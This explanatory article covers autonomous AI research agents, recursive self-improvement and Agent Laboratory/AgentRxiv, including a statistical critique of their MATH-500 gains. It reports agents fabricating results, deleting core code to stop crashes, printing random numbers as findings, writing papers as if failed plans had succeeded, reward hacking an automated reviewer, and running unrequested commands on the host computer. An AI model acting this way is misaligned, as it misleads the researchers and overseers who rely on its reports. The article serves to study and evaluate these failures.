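# Autonomous AI research agents and their role in scientific discovery and AI design

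## What an AI research agent is and how its work can be judged

An AI research agent is a language-model system that carries out several steps of a research project by itself, using tools such as code and search. It may look up earlier work, propose an idea, write a program to test it, run the test and draft a paper. Many of these agents do research on AI itself, where the whole experiment can be run on a computer. This raises the questions of how good the research is and what happens if AI systems take over the design of later AI systems.

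*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines a research agent fairly broadly, as any language-model system that handles at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Someone who types questions into a chatbot and decides what to do with every answer is not using a research agent in this sense.

### One small project, from question to paper

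Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new prompt (the written instructions a language model gets along with a problem) helps the model solve mathematics problems. The researcher gives the question to an agent, which first searches a database of papers, reads the abstracts, opens the few papers that look relevant and takes notes on which prompts people have already tried. At this stage, the agent can make mistakes such as citing a paper that does not exist or missing one that already answered the question.

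The agent uses the notes to form a hypothesis, for example that a model will make fewer mistakes if the prompt tells it to substitute its answer back into the problem. It then writes a program that sends each problem to the model with the old prompt and again with the new one, and compares the replies with an answer key. The problems usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their results. One benchmark, MATH-500, has 500 competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. The agent spends much of the experiment fixing crashes. It reads the error message, edits the code and tries again.

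If the old prompt gets 351 of the 500 problems right and the new one gets 391, the score rises from 70.2% to 78.2%. That is a gain of 8 percentage points, or a relative gain of 11.4% (8 divided by 70.2). A paper can report either figure, and the relative gain looks bigger.

The agent then has to analyse the result, which is difficult because a higher score can have several causes. If the new prompt makes the model write answers three times as long, or the new method samples five answers and takes a majority vote, the gain may come from inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. A fair test would give the old prompt the same amount of compute. The gain may also come from luck if the agent tried many prompts and kept the best. Suppose twenty prompts are equally good, each with a 70% chance of getting any given problem right. On 500 problems, luck alone typically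 moves a score about 2 points up or down, and the best of the twenty will score about 74% on average. (With a mix of easy and hard problems, the scatter is smaller but does not vanish.) Reporting that 74% is test-set selection, which means choosing the best of many methods by their score on the same questions used to report the result. The agent can avoid this by picking the winner on one set of problems and reporting its score on a fresh set.

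Finally, the agent drafts the paper, makes the figures and may pass the draft to another model for criticism. Some systems split the whole research process among several agents with assigned roles, an arrangement called an agent laboratory. Capitalized, Agent Laboratory is a specific system of this kind that Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published in 2025.

### What is inside an agent, and how its score can mislead

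*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as A = (M, H; E). M is the base model, meaning the language model itself. H is the harness, usually called the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a base model into an agent. E is the environment, meaning the tasks the agent works on and their rules. This notation separates changes to the base model from changes to the harness, which are commonly confused. In the example above, the prompt is part of H, so improving it doesn't change the base model. Headlines about a model that "improved itself" often describe this kind of change.

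The environment matters too, because it includes the score. An agent whose only instruction is to raise the MATH-500 score could write a program that reads the answer key. That would raise the score without enabling the model to solve any new problems. This is called reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. The problem is an old one. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese explainer on self-improving AI, a discovery program called EURISKO that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1981 ended up forging entries in its own list of discoverers. This required no ill intent, since the program searched for whatever earned credit, including false entries.

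### Tool, assistant, or the one running the project

News about "AI making discoveries" mixes up at least three kinds of system. One is the specialised tool, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape a protein folds into from its amino acid sequence. Its public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people still define the problem, select the training data and choose the measure of success for such a predictor.

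An assistant does more of the work but still takes direction from a person. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, a 2025 survey, describes this level as one where the human supplies the initial hypothesis, the agent carries out a defined stage such as a series of experiments, and control then returns to the human. In the prompt project, an assistant would code and run a comparison that the researcher designed.

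An AI that runs the project chooses the hypothesis, sees the result and decides what to try next. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also revise their hypotheses based on experiments, and says a language model that writes a research paper does not necessarily qualify. King has a stake in this definition, having built one of the earliest systems to meet it, but the distinction is useful because writing is the easiest stage of research to imitate.

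A single system can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop of July 2025, borrow a division of AI research into six kinds of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying what others have done. Research scientists do most of the work of creating hypotheses and designing experiments, and research engineers do most of the running and analysing. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed most valuable for the engineering work. A year later *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, reported a similar split in the model's own development. On its scale of autonomy, level 4 means that AI plans, executes and iterates within objectives set by humans, and level 5 means that it also picks the objectives.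 Running experiments reached level 4. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was generally at level 2 and never went above 3. These are the contributors' own ratings of one project, so the exact levels deserve little weight.

### Work that a program can check

A verifiable task is one whose result a program can score automatically. The clearest example is writing a proof in a formal language, which lets software such as Lean check every step. FunSearch found new mathematical results by having a language model propose programs and an evaluator run and score them. The model can propose any number of nonsensical programs because the evaluator discards them.

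Open-ended research has no such evaluator. The agent must choose its hypotheses and evidence and decide when the question is answered, and a person or another model has to judge whether it chose well. Models are unreliable judges. According to Ding and colleagues, the builders of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded its own work. Human experts do better but cost more. In a shadow evaluation, experts give an agent the research question from their own unpublished paper and grade its answer, so the agent cannot simply look up what they found.

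A program can grade only part of most real projects. It can score a new prompt on MATH-500 in minutes, but no program can determine whether the idea is new, whether it works for the reason the paper gives, or whether it matters.

### Improving a system once, and improving the improver

AI research automation is the handing over to AI systems of the work of developing AI. It comes in degrees. Toner and colleagues apply the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI development, all the way to a process that AI systems drive entirely. Recursive self-improvement is a narrower idea, and Liu and colleagues' notation helps to pin it down. They write one round of improvement as

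Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the thing that changes (a prompt, a scaffold, a base model), Φ is the feedback on it, and I is the "improver", the machinery that proposes changes, tests them and picks which to keep. A loop can run for a hundred rounds with the same I. The prompts get better and better, while the procedure that finds them stays as good or bad as it was on the first day. The process becomes recursive when I improves as well, so that an improved AI system is also better at producing the next improvement.

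In principle, one can test whether an improver is getting better at improving AI systems by giving the first-round and tenth-round improvers the same starting system and budget, then comparing how well their successors perform. Rising task scores cannot replace that comparison. Wen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published work in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that some systems do get better at producing updates in limited settings, but that no study yet establishes self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

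Sources disagree about whether recursive self-improvement requires humans to be absent. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (November 2026) equates it with full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes any process in which AI helps its own research and development and the resulting systems help still more, and treats full autonomy as the case most likely to become explosive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows for a mix of agents, people and automated evaluators, and adds the word "autonomous" when it means full automation. AI companies are no more consistent, and some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). By that definition, it has been happening for years, since engineers already use one generation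 of models to help write the code for the next.

The wide definition seems better, provided the gains do feed back into the ability to improve. Whether gains compound and how many people remain involved are separate questions, and a definition that combines them makes it hard to describe a laboratory where progress compounds while a few humans still approve the experiments.

### From Good's argument to machine-written papers

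The idea that machines could speed up science by designing better machines goes back at least to a 1962 essay by Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He predicted that the result would be "an explosive development in science". The better-known version of the argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

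The first steps of Good's argument follow from the definition, but the explosion also requires the assumption that each generation's extra skill outruns the extra difficulty of the next improvement. Later writers examined this assumption with growth models from economics. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations drop that condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came decades later. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the concept to writings from 2001 and 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, who already used it to mean a growing capacity to improve, not just better performance.

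Programs have done parts of science since the 1960s. DENDRAL, developed at Stanford in the 1960s and 1970s, inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. Adam, the robot that King's group built in the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and updated the probabilities of its hypotheses. In AI research, the forerunner was automated machine learning, or AutoML. Auto-WEKA (2013) treated choosing a learning algorithm and its settings as a single search problem. In AutoML, a person specifies the options, and the program trains many candidates, measures each one's error on data held back from training, and selects the one with the lowest error. From 2017, neural architecture search applied the same method to the layout of neural networks. AutoML could search only the options it was given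 and could not write down an idea, but the measure it optimized also served as the check on its result.

Language models can write almost any program and put almost any idea into words. In 2024, The AI Scientist became one of the first systems to go from an idea to a finished manuscript, followed by a simulated peer review. Ding and colleagues write that the capability carried over to such systems without the verification. They examined 24 runnable research systems, a few of which predate language-model agents. Of these, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any check that their findings were new. Classifying the systems involved judgement, and the two people doing it agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files, so the last figure is rough. Even so, these gaps explain why a finished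 paper is weak evidence that an agent has done research, since its claim may rest on a poor baseline or on one lucky run out of fifty.

Researchers therefore look for other evidence, but all of it has limitations. Toner and colleagues found that existing benchmarks are insufficient for tracking how far AI research automation has gone, and that information from inside the companies depends on "patchy, voluntary releases". They also warned that new data may not settle the argument, since people who expect an explosion and those who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how research works.

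| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scored tasks | An automatic score for an agent's work on a set problem | Reward hacking and test-set selection can raise the score, and someone else has already chosen the problem |
| Comparison with human research | Experts grade an agent's work against human standards, for instance in a shadow evaluation | Expert time is expensive, so samples are small, and graders disagree |
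| Case reports | A team describes a discovery that its system made or helped to make | The team picks the success, and the failed attempts often go unreported |
| Public records of discovery | Counts of open problems solved, with dates | The human share of the work is often unclear, and the count favours problems that suit AI |
| Self-modifying systems | Scores of successive versions of an agent that rewrites its own scaffold or trains a model | A better score on tasks does not show a better improver |
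| Company measurements | The share of code or research tasks that AI handles inside a company | Companies choose what to release, and a large share of the work need not mean much faster progress |
| Theory | Models of how research effort turns into progress | The answer hangs on quantities that nobody has measured well |

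## How Agent Laboratory and AgentRxiv work and what they reported

Agent Laboratory and AgentRxiv are two connected research systems from early 2025. Agent Laboratory takes a research idea from a person and returns a report and the code for the experiments. AgentRxiv gives agents a shared archive where they can read and build on papers by earlier agents. Using both systems, agents running on one language model found prompting methods that raised another model's score on MATH-500. The models are now well out of date, but the systems remain useful examples because their prompts, settings and a long list of their failures were published.

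### From a research idea to a report

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) splits a project into literature review, experimentation and report writing. A language model plays the roles of PhD student, postdoc, machine-learning engineer, software engineer and professor. A single sentence describes each role, such as "You are a computer science PhD student at a top university". The prompt then adds instructions for the current stage and a list of commands the agent may use. The postdoc agent therefore has no more knowledge than the PhD student agent, but it takes part at different points and has different commands.

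The PhD agent does the literature review. It searches arXiv, the public archive where researchers post papers before peer review, and can fetch the abstracts of the 20 papers closest to a query, open a full paper, or add a paper to the review with a short summary. It stops when it has collected a set number of papers, five in the published settings. This was the system's least reliable stage. It failed in 20% to 40% of runs, depending on the model, often because the agent kept requesting abstracts until it ran out of steps.

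In the experimentation phase, the PhD and postdoc agents first discuss and agree on a plan that names the models, datasets and steps. They are instructed to aim for a very simple experiment. The engineer agents then write code to load the data, and a module called mle-solver writes and runs the experiment. Afterwards, the PhD and postdoc agents read the code and results and agree on what the results mean. Their prompt for this discussion includes a questionable instruction to find an "exciting interpretation" that could make "a compelling paper".

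In the last phase, the PhD and professor agents write the report with a module called paper-solver. A person can run the system in autonomous mode, where they supply the idea and the agents do everything else, or in co-pilot mode. In co-pilot mode, the process pauses after each stage so the person can accept the work or send it back with notes, for example to add a missing paper to the literature review.

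### How the system writes code and scores it

The mle-solver works in a loop:

1. It writes a first program from the plan and the literature notes. In later rounds, it picks one of its best programs so far and either edits a range of lines or writes a whole new file.
2. It runs the program. If the program crashes, a repair tool receives the code and the error message and tries to fix it. After two or three failed repairs, the solver moves on to another version.
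3. If the program runs, a language model in the role of a professor reads the plan, the code and the printed output, and gives a score between 0 and 1.
4. The solver writes a short reflection on how to avoid the error or raise the score.
5. A program that scores well enough joins the pool of best programs, and the loop starts again.

The published settings allow only three rounds. The score is a language model's judgement of how well the program followed the plan and produced the right sort of output, so a program that only looks as if it ran the experiment could score well.

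Schmidgall and colleagues also tested the solver on ten problems from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. They scored its programs by their performance on data held back from training, instead of by the professor's opinion. The solver beat the median human entrant on six of the ten problems and earned four medals. Two rival agents, AIDE and OpenHands, earned two each. This shows that the solver can write decent machine-learning code when its feedback is measured performance, but it is little evidence of how well the full research process works, because there the feedback comes from another model.

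The paper-solver applies much the same loop to text. It lays out eight standard sections, fills them in, edits the draft line by line and checks after each edit that the document still compiles. An automated reviewer, adapted from The AI Scientist, scores the drafts using the review form of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In Schmidgall and colleagues' public *Agent Laboratory* repository (2025), this score is a weighted average of nine ratings, with about 45% of the weight on the overall rating and 18% on the paper's contribution. The reviewing function receives the research plan and the draft, but not the code or its output, so it cannot check whether the reported experiment was run.

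Once a draft is ready, three reviewer agents comment on it, and the PhD agent decides whether to finish or return to an earlier stage.

### What human reviewers thought of the papers

To measure the quality of the results, Schmidgall and colleagues had Agent Laboratory write 15 papers in autonomous mode, one on each of five questions with each of three OpenAI models. One question was whether word order affects how language models answer multiple-choice tests. Ten volunteer PhD students each reviewed three randomly assigned papers, or about two reviews per paper. They rated the experiments, the writing and the usefulness of such a tool from 1 to 5, and gave each paper an overall NeurIPS-style score from 1 to 10.

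| Model running the laboratory | Experiments (of 5) | Writing (of 5) | Usefulness (of 5) | Overall, human reviewers (of 10) | Overall, automated reviewer (of 10) | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 6.2 | $2.33 |
| o1-mini | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 6.0 | $7.51 |
| o1-preview | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 | $13.10 |

The human reviewers gave the papers an average of 3.8 out of 10, between "reject" (3) and "borderline reject" (4). Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024 averaged 5.85. The automated reviewer gave the same papers an average of 6.1, slightly above the average for accepted papers. It also ranked the three models in the opposite order from the humans.

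With around ten human reviews per model, the differences between models are too small to mean much. The gap between human and automated scores is much larger and appears for all three models. This is somewhat surprising, because in an earlier test on 500 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, the automated reviewer's accept-or-reject decisions were 65% accurate, against 66% for human reviewers. A plausible explanation is that the automated reviewer relies on features that usually accompany good work when people write the papers, such as a clear structure and confident results. A language model can produce those features even when the work is poor. Whatever the cause, the paper-solver was using unreliable scores to choose between drafts.

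The high usefulness ratings are compatible with the low overall scores because the usefulness question was about the value of a tool that can generate such a report by itself. A reviewer could reject a paper and still like the idea of getting a first draft for a few dollars. With GPT-4o, writing the report cost $1.73 of the $2.33 total, and running the experiments cost $0.18.

In a second study, researchers guided the system in co-pilot mode through two papers each, one on a topic of their own and one from the list of five. Outside reviewers gave these papers 4.38 on average, 0.58 more than the autonomous ones. Ratings for quality and soundness rose the most, while significance and contribution barely changed. This is weak evidence, since the average for each group of papers is always a multiple of 0.25, which suggests that only four researchers took part. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote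 in January 2025 that human feedback "significantly improves" the research, but they dropped "significantly" from the abstract of the conference version published that November.

Researchers who guided the agents rated experiment quality at 2.38 out of 5, lower than the 3.2 that reviewers gave autonomous papers from the same model. The researchers' feedback pointed to the difficulty of getting the agents to carry out exactly the project the researchers had in mind.

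### A shared archive for agents

Agent Laboratory could not use what it had found in earlier runs. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) added a preprint server for agents, modelled on arXiv. Each laboratory uploads its finished papers to the server, where every other connected laboratory can find them immediately.

The server searches by meaning instead of by keyword. A small language model converts each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The server converts an agent's search query in the same way and ranks the papers by cosine similarity:

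cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the query and d is the embedding of a paper. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A search for "making a model check its own answer" can therefore return a paper on "self-verification" that shares none of those words. The ranking depends only on subject matter, so a paper with a false result can rank first.

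### Forty papers on one benchmark

For the main experiment, Schmidgall and Moor ran Agent Laboratory in autonomous mode, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in all the agent roles. They gave it the general direction "Improve accuracy on MATH-500 using reasoning and prompt engineering" instead of a specific idea. The agents had to come up with their own methods and test them on a different model, GPT-4o mini. In the notation of the previous section, they were improving the scaffold around GPT-4o mini. Their discoveries did not change o3-mini or the laboratory's own prompts, and the only part of the improver that grew was its library.

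Sample instructions in the *Agent Laboratory* repository give the agents a narrow task, a single experiment "aimed at maximizing performance on the test set" that must use all 500 questions. The scores could therefore reflect methods selected for their results on the test set.

The laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row. Before each one, it reviewed five papers from arXiv and five from its own earlier output. GPT-4o mini scored 70.2% with a plain prompt and about 71% with a standard instruction to reason step by step. The agents' early methods did little better. One of them, Context-Aware Recursive Uncertainty Calibration, reached 71.4%. Later methods passed 72% and then 74%, and the best, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging (SDA), reached 78.2%.

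Schmidgall and Moor then repeated the procedure without giving the agents access to earlier agent papers, although the agents could still search arXiv. The best scores were 73.4% and 73.8%, with little progress after about the tenth paper. Schmidgall and Moor concluded that building on earlier work was important for continued improvement. The agents also gave papers sequel titles, such as "Meta-Mirror Prompting 2", without being told to, which fits this conclusion. Three more single-laboratory runs averaged 77.4%, so the first run's result was repeatable.

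In another experiment, three laboratories worked at the same time and shared their papers through AgentRxiv. Their best method reached 79.8%, and the three laboratories averaged 78.7%.

| Set-up | Papers | Best MATH-500 score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with a plain prompt | – | 70.2% | – |
| Laboratories without access to earlier agent papers | 40 each | 73.4% and 73.8% | not given |
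| One laboratory with access | 40 | 78.2% | $92.0 |
| Three linked laboratories | 120 | 79.8% | $279.6 |

The three linked laboratories cost three times as much as one and scored 1.6 percentage points higher. Schmidgall and Moor acknowledge the inefficiency and attribute it partly to laboratories independently testing similar ideas. They emphasize the gain in speed, as the linked laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. Seven seems to be the count per laboratory. If so, the three had written about 21 papers in total by then, and linking them saved time but hardly any research effort.

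The experiments ran on a laptop that called OpenAI's models over the internet. Papers took 1.36 hours on average to produce, though one took almost 12. Schmidgall and Moor report an average cost of $3.11 per paper, but their totals work out to about $2.30, and they do not explain the difference.

Schmidgall and Moor also tried SDA on tests it was not designed for. With GPT-4o mini, it raised the score from 36.4% to 38.9% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), from 63.1% to 70.8% on MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 fields) and from 74.9% to 81.6% on MedQA (medical licensing questions). The results were more mixed across five models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini. Average scores rose from 79.6% to 85.6% on MedQA and from 74.0% to 77.6% on MMLU-Pro, but only from 82.3% to 83.3% on MATH-500, and they fell slightly on GPQA. The researchers left out reasoning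 models, partly because some did not allow a setting that SDA needs.

### One problem through Simultaneous Divergence Averaging

That setting is temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. SDA has the model solve each problem twice, once at low temperature as a "Precise Solver" and once at high temperature as a "Creative Evaluator". Each time, the model writes a full solution, gives a final answer and states how confident it is.

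In an example invented to illustrate the method, the question is how many positive divisors 360 has. The Precise Solver factors 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, multiplies (3 + 1)(2 + 1)(1 + 1) and answers 24, with a confidence of 0.9. The Creative Evaluator lists pairs of numbers that multiply to 360, misses 8 × 45 and answers 22, with a confidence of 0.7.

SDA next converts both solutions into embeddings and calculates their cosine similarity, the same measure that AgentRxiv uses for search. It compares the result with a threshold that Schmidgall and Moor describe only as "dynamically calibrated". If, for example, the similarity is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.75, the solutions count as inconsistent, and SDA prompts the model again to reconcile them. The model may then find the missing pair and answer 24. If the similarity were 0.8, SDA would skip this step and take the answer with the higher confidence,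 which is also 24.

SDA compares the full text of the solutions, not just their answers. Two solutions that follow the same method but differ in the last line of arithmetic can therefore count as consistent despite having different answers, and SDA then chooses between them based on the model's stated confidence. Two correct solutions that use different methods can also trigger an unnecessary extra step. SDA needs two or three model calls per problem, while the plain prompt needs one.

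### Invented results and other failures

Schmidgall and Moor describe invented results as arguably the most prevalent problem they faced. In some of the agents' papers, the reported numbers did not match the experiment. One source of the problem was the code repair tool, which erased core parts of methods and left placeholders, even though its prompt told it to stay as close as possible to the original code. For example, if the code that compares two solutions crashed, the tool could remove the error by deleting the comparison. The program would then run, and the agents would write it up as a test of a method it no longer contained.

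Sometimes the code even used a random number generator to print realistic-looking results, and people could detect this only by reading the code.

At the writing stage, the system also made up plausible numbers in some papers when an experiment had run out of attempts, though it usually reported accurately that it had not tested the method properly. Schmidgall and Moor suspect reward hacking. They speculate that the automated reviewer gives higher scores to papers with better results, and the paper-solver keeps the highest-scoring draft. This fits the system's design, since the reviewer never sees the code.

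The agents planned some experiments that were impossible to run. For example, some plans depended on changing the temperature of OpenAI's reasoning models, which users could not do. When the agents got an error, they removed the temperature setting, which made the method meaningless, and then wrote the paper as though they had followed the plan. The workflow did not let them revise a plan during an experiment.

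Schmidgall and Moor report that "a large percentage" of experiments scored around 0% because of major bugs, even though the solver's prompt includes an instruction in capitals that a method must not get 0%. They blame this partly on the small number of solver rounds and expect larger gains with more rounds, but they did not test that. The solver also sometimes shut down the whole process with an exit command, or ran commands on the host computer without being asked, mostly to install missing software. In the original Agent Laboratory paper, Schmidgall and colleagues saw no harm from such commands but recommended safeguards.

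Because of these problems, people checked the code and output behind every accuracy figure before Schmidgall and Moor reported it. The published scores are therefore much more trustworthy than the agents' own papers. But the system was less autonomous than it sounds, since it needed people to separate its real results from its fake ones. Checking figures before publication also does not by itself stop later agents from reading a faulty paper in the archive.

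*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) independently tested Agent Laboratory and a version of The AI Scientist on an invented task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have seen it in training. Neither system used the test data for training, but both sometimes ran experiments on only part of the data, or on data they had made up, without mentioning it in the papers they wrote. Luo and colleagues then checked how well a language model could spot such flawed research. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

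### Were the methods new?

Schmidgall and Moor ran the abstracts of their best-performing papers through three plagiarism detectors, which found no matches. Such tools look for copied wording and can miss copied ideas, which other researchers had found in AI-generated papers. Schmidgall and Moor therefore also read papers themselves, and judged that some of the better methods had elements of novelty but were "primarily perturbations of existing algorithms".

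SDA fits that description. It most closely resembles self-consistency, an established technique that takes a majority vote over several answers. Other researchers had already used a model's confidence to weigh its answers, or had the model combine several lines of reasoning into one. SDA's contribution is to combine two temperatures, a similarity check and a further prompt for disagreements. Schmidgall and Moor call it "a potentially novel contribution" and add that other papers from the system may not be novel.

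## What the gains on MATH-500 show and do not show

Schmidgall and Moor concluded from their MATH-500 scores that autonomous agents "may play a role in designing future AI systems". The scores support this only if the gain is not due to luck and comes from the ideas in the agents' methods. The gain should also hold on problems and models the agents did not use while searching for those methods.

### Forty more correct answers

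SDA, the single laboratory's best method, solved 40 more of the 500 problems than the plain prompt (391 against 351). Judging whether luck could produce this difference requires knowing how many individual answers changed, because the gain is stronger evidence if SDA fixed 40 problems and broke none than if it fixed 140 and broke 100.

Schmidgall and Moor do not give that count, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 100 answers changed, 70 from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. If SDA were no better than the plain prompt, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 100 tosses, the average number of heads is 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. Seventy is 20 above the average, so z, the distance from the average in standard deviations, is 20 / 5 = 4. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

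Other counts lead to a similar conclusion. The plain prompt got 149 problems wrong, so SDA fixed at most 149. If it fixed all of them, it must have broken 109 others to end up 40 ahead. With those 258 changes, z is 40 / √258, or about 2.5, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 80 comparisons.

This reasoning works for a method that someone chose before seeing any scores. But SDA is the famous one of the laboratory's 40 papers because it scored highest.

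### The best of forty tries

The standard error of a score, meaning its typical random error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.702 × 0.298 / 500) ≈ 0.020

or about 2 percentage points. Here p is the true accuracy and n is the number of problems. Suppose all 40 papers had tested methods exactly as good as the plain prompt, with independent errors. The highest of 40 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.16 standard errors above the middle, so the winner would look about 4.4 points better than it was. A laboratory that had discovered nothing could expect a best score of about 74.6%.

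The 4.4 points are an upper bound, because the formula includes the luck of which problems are on the test. Every method was tested on the same 500 problems, so an easy set would raise all the scores together. Scores for equally good methods would still differ, mostly because of the model's own randomness, which matters only on problems it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. If GPT-4o mini always solved 60% of the problems, never solved 20%, and had an even chance on the remaining 20%, its average would still be 70%. But only 100 answers could vary, so the standard error would fall to 1 point, and the best of 40 would look only about 2.2 points better than it is.

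Measurements on other models are consistent with this. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested about thirty models on MATH-500, running each three times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). For most models, the standard deviation between runs was between 0.1 and 2 points. One small reasoning model scored 84.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the formula above would give 1.6. Different methods probably vary more than repeated runs of a single method, since each may suit particular problems in the set. The right correction for AgentRxiv is therefore below 4.4 points, but probably not close to zero.

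The number of tries is also uncertain. Each paper allowed three rounds of programming, and counting every round as a separate try gives 120 tries and raises the upper bound to about 5.3 points. But many experiments scored around 0% because of bugs and could not have produced the top score.

Even 5.3 points would not explain a gain of 8. If the plain prompt's true accuracy is 70.2%, the chance that at least one of 40 methods with the same accuracy gets 391 answers right is about 1 in 500. But the two laboratories without access to earlier agent papers may have found no real improvement, since their best scores were only 3.2 and 3.6 points above the plain prompt.

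Schmidgall and Moor report no results on held-out problems, which would have given a direct answer. Such problems would have been easy to find, since MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from, has 12,500 problems. They describe each new record as the highest accuracy "on the test set". The archive may make the selection problem somewhat worse. Later agents read which methods had scored well on these 500 problems and built on them, so a lucky early score could influence later research. This effect is probably modest, though, because a short prompting method cannot store much information about 500 problems.

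### What the plain model scores

The weakest assumption in all of these calculations may be that the 70.2% baseline is correct. DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4o mini*, a page of published results for the model, lists the same score for the MATH benchmark. The match could be a coincidence, since 351 correct answers out of 500 also gives exactly 70.2%. But Schmidgall and Moor may have taken the figure from a published list, in which case the prompt, settings and answer checker could differ from those used for SDA.

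Other testers got higher scores from the same model, GPT-4o mini, without any special method. Vals AI's *MATH 500* gives 72.6% for one call per problem, although Vals AI drew its own 500 problems from MATH, so its set may differ from the standard one. Artificial Analysis's *MATH-500 Benchmark* uses the standard 500, and the model scored 78.9% on it, according to Design for Online's *OpenAI*, which relays Artificial Analysis's data.

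| Test of GPT-4o mini | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, Schmidgall and Moor | 70.2% |
| Step-by-step prompt, Schmidgall and Moor | about 71% |
| One call per problem, Vals AI | 72.6% |
| SDA, Schmidgall and Moor | 78.2% |
| Artificial Analysis, as relayed by Design for Online | 78.9% |

The last figure is higher than SDA's. SDA may still help, because Artificial Analysis may have used a better prompt or a more forgiving answer checker, and either could have raised SDA's score too. But ordinary differences in testing can be as large as the whole gain the agents reported. The estimate of luck also depends heavily on the plain model's true accuracy. If that were 72.6%, the chance that one of 40 equally good methods reached 78.2% would be about 1 in 9 instead of 1 in 500.

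Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the software used for testing, or the computer it ran on, could change a score. The largest such changes were on exams with only 30 or 40 problems, where one answer is worth around 3 points. The solution is to run the baseline and the new method through the same program on the same day.

### Two or three calls against one

SDA makes two or three model calls per problem, while both baselines make one. Some of its gain could therefore come from the extra inference-time compute, and the similarity check and confidence ratings may contribute little.

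A fair rival would be a majority vote over three plain answers, which uses at least as many calls. Schmidgall and Moor do not report one. Arithmetic gives a rough idea of what it might score. If every problem had a 70% chance of a correct answer and the three answers were independent, at least two would be right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

That is 78.4%, almost exactly SDA's score. But the assumption overstates the gain from voting, because some problems are much harder than others. In the earlier example, where the model always solves 60% of problems, never solves 20% and has an even chance on the rest, voting gains nothing, because the probability that at least two of three answers to an even-chance problem are right is still one half. Real votes do a little better, since wrong answers often differ from each other while right answers match.

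A plain vote could thus score anywhere from about 70% to 78%, and only an experiment can narrow the range. Vals AI lists GPT-4o mini at $0.60 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or piece of a word), so 1,500 answers of 700 tokens each would cost 63 cents, compared with the $92 the laboratory spent on its search.

Differences in tuning also complicate the comparison. SDA runs at two temperatures, and temperature alone can change accuracy. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it made a difference of up to 15 points across nine models and three mathematics tests, so they recommend finding the best temperature for each model before comparing. The agents looked for better methods across 40 papers, but nobody seems to have put comparable effort into the plain prompt.

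### Other tests and other models

Results on other benchmarks are better evidence for SDA, because the agents had not chosen it for its scores there. With GPT-4o mini, it gained 7.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 6.7 on MedQA. Its 70.8% on MMLU-Pro is well above both Schmidgall and Moor's baseline of 63.1% and the independent baseline of 64.8% that Design for Online lists. The GPQA Diamond result is weaker evidence. That benchmark has only 198 questions, SDA's gain is five more correct answers, and its 38.9% is below the independent baseline of 42.6%.

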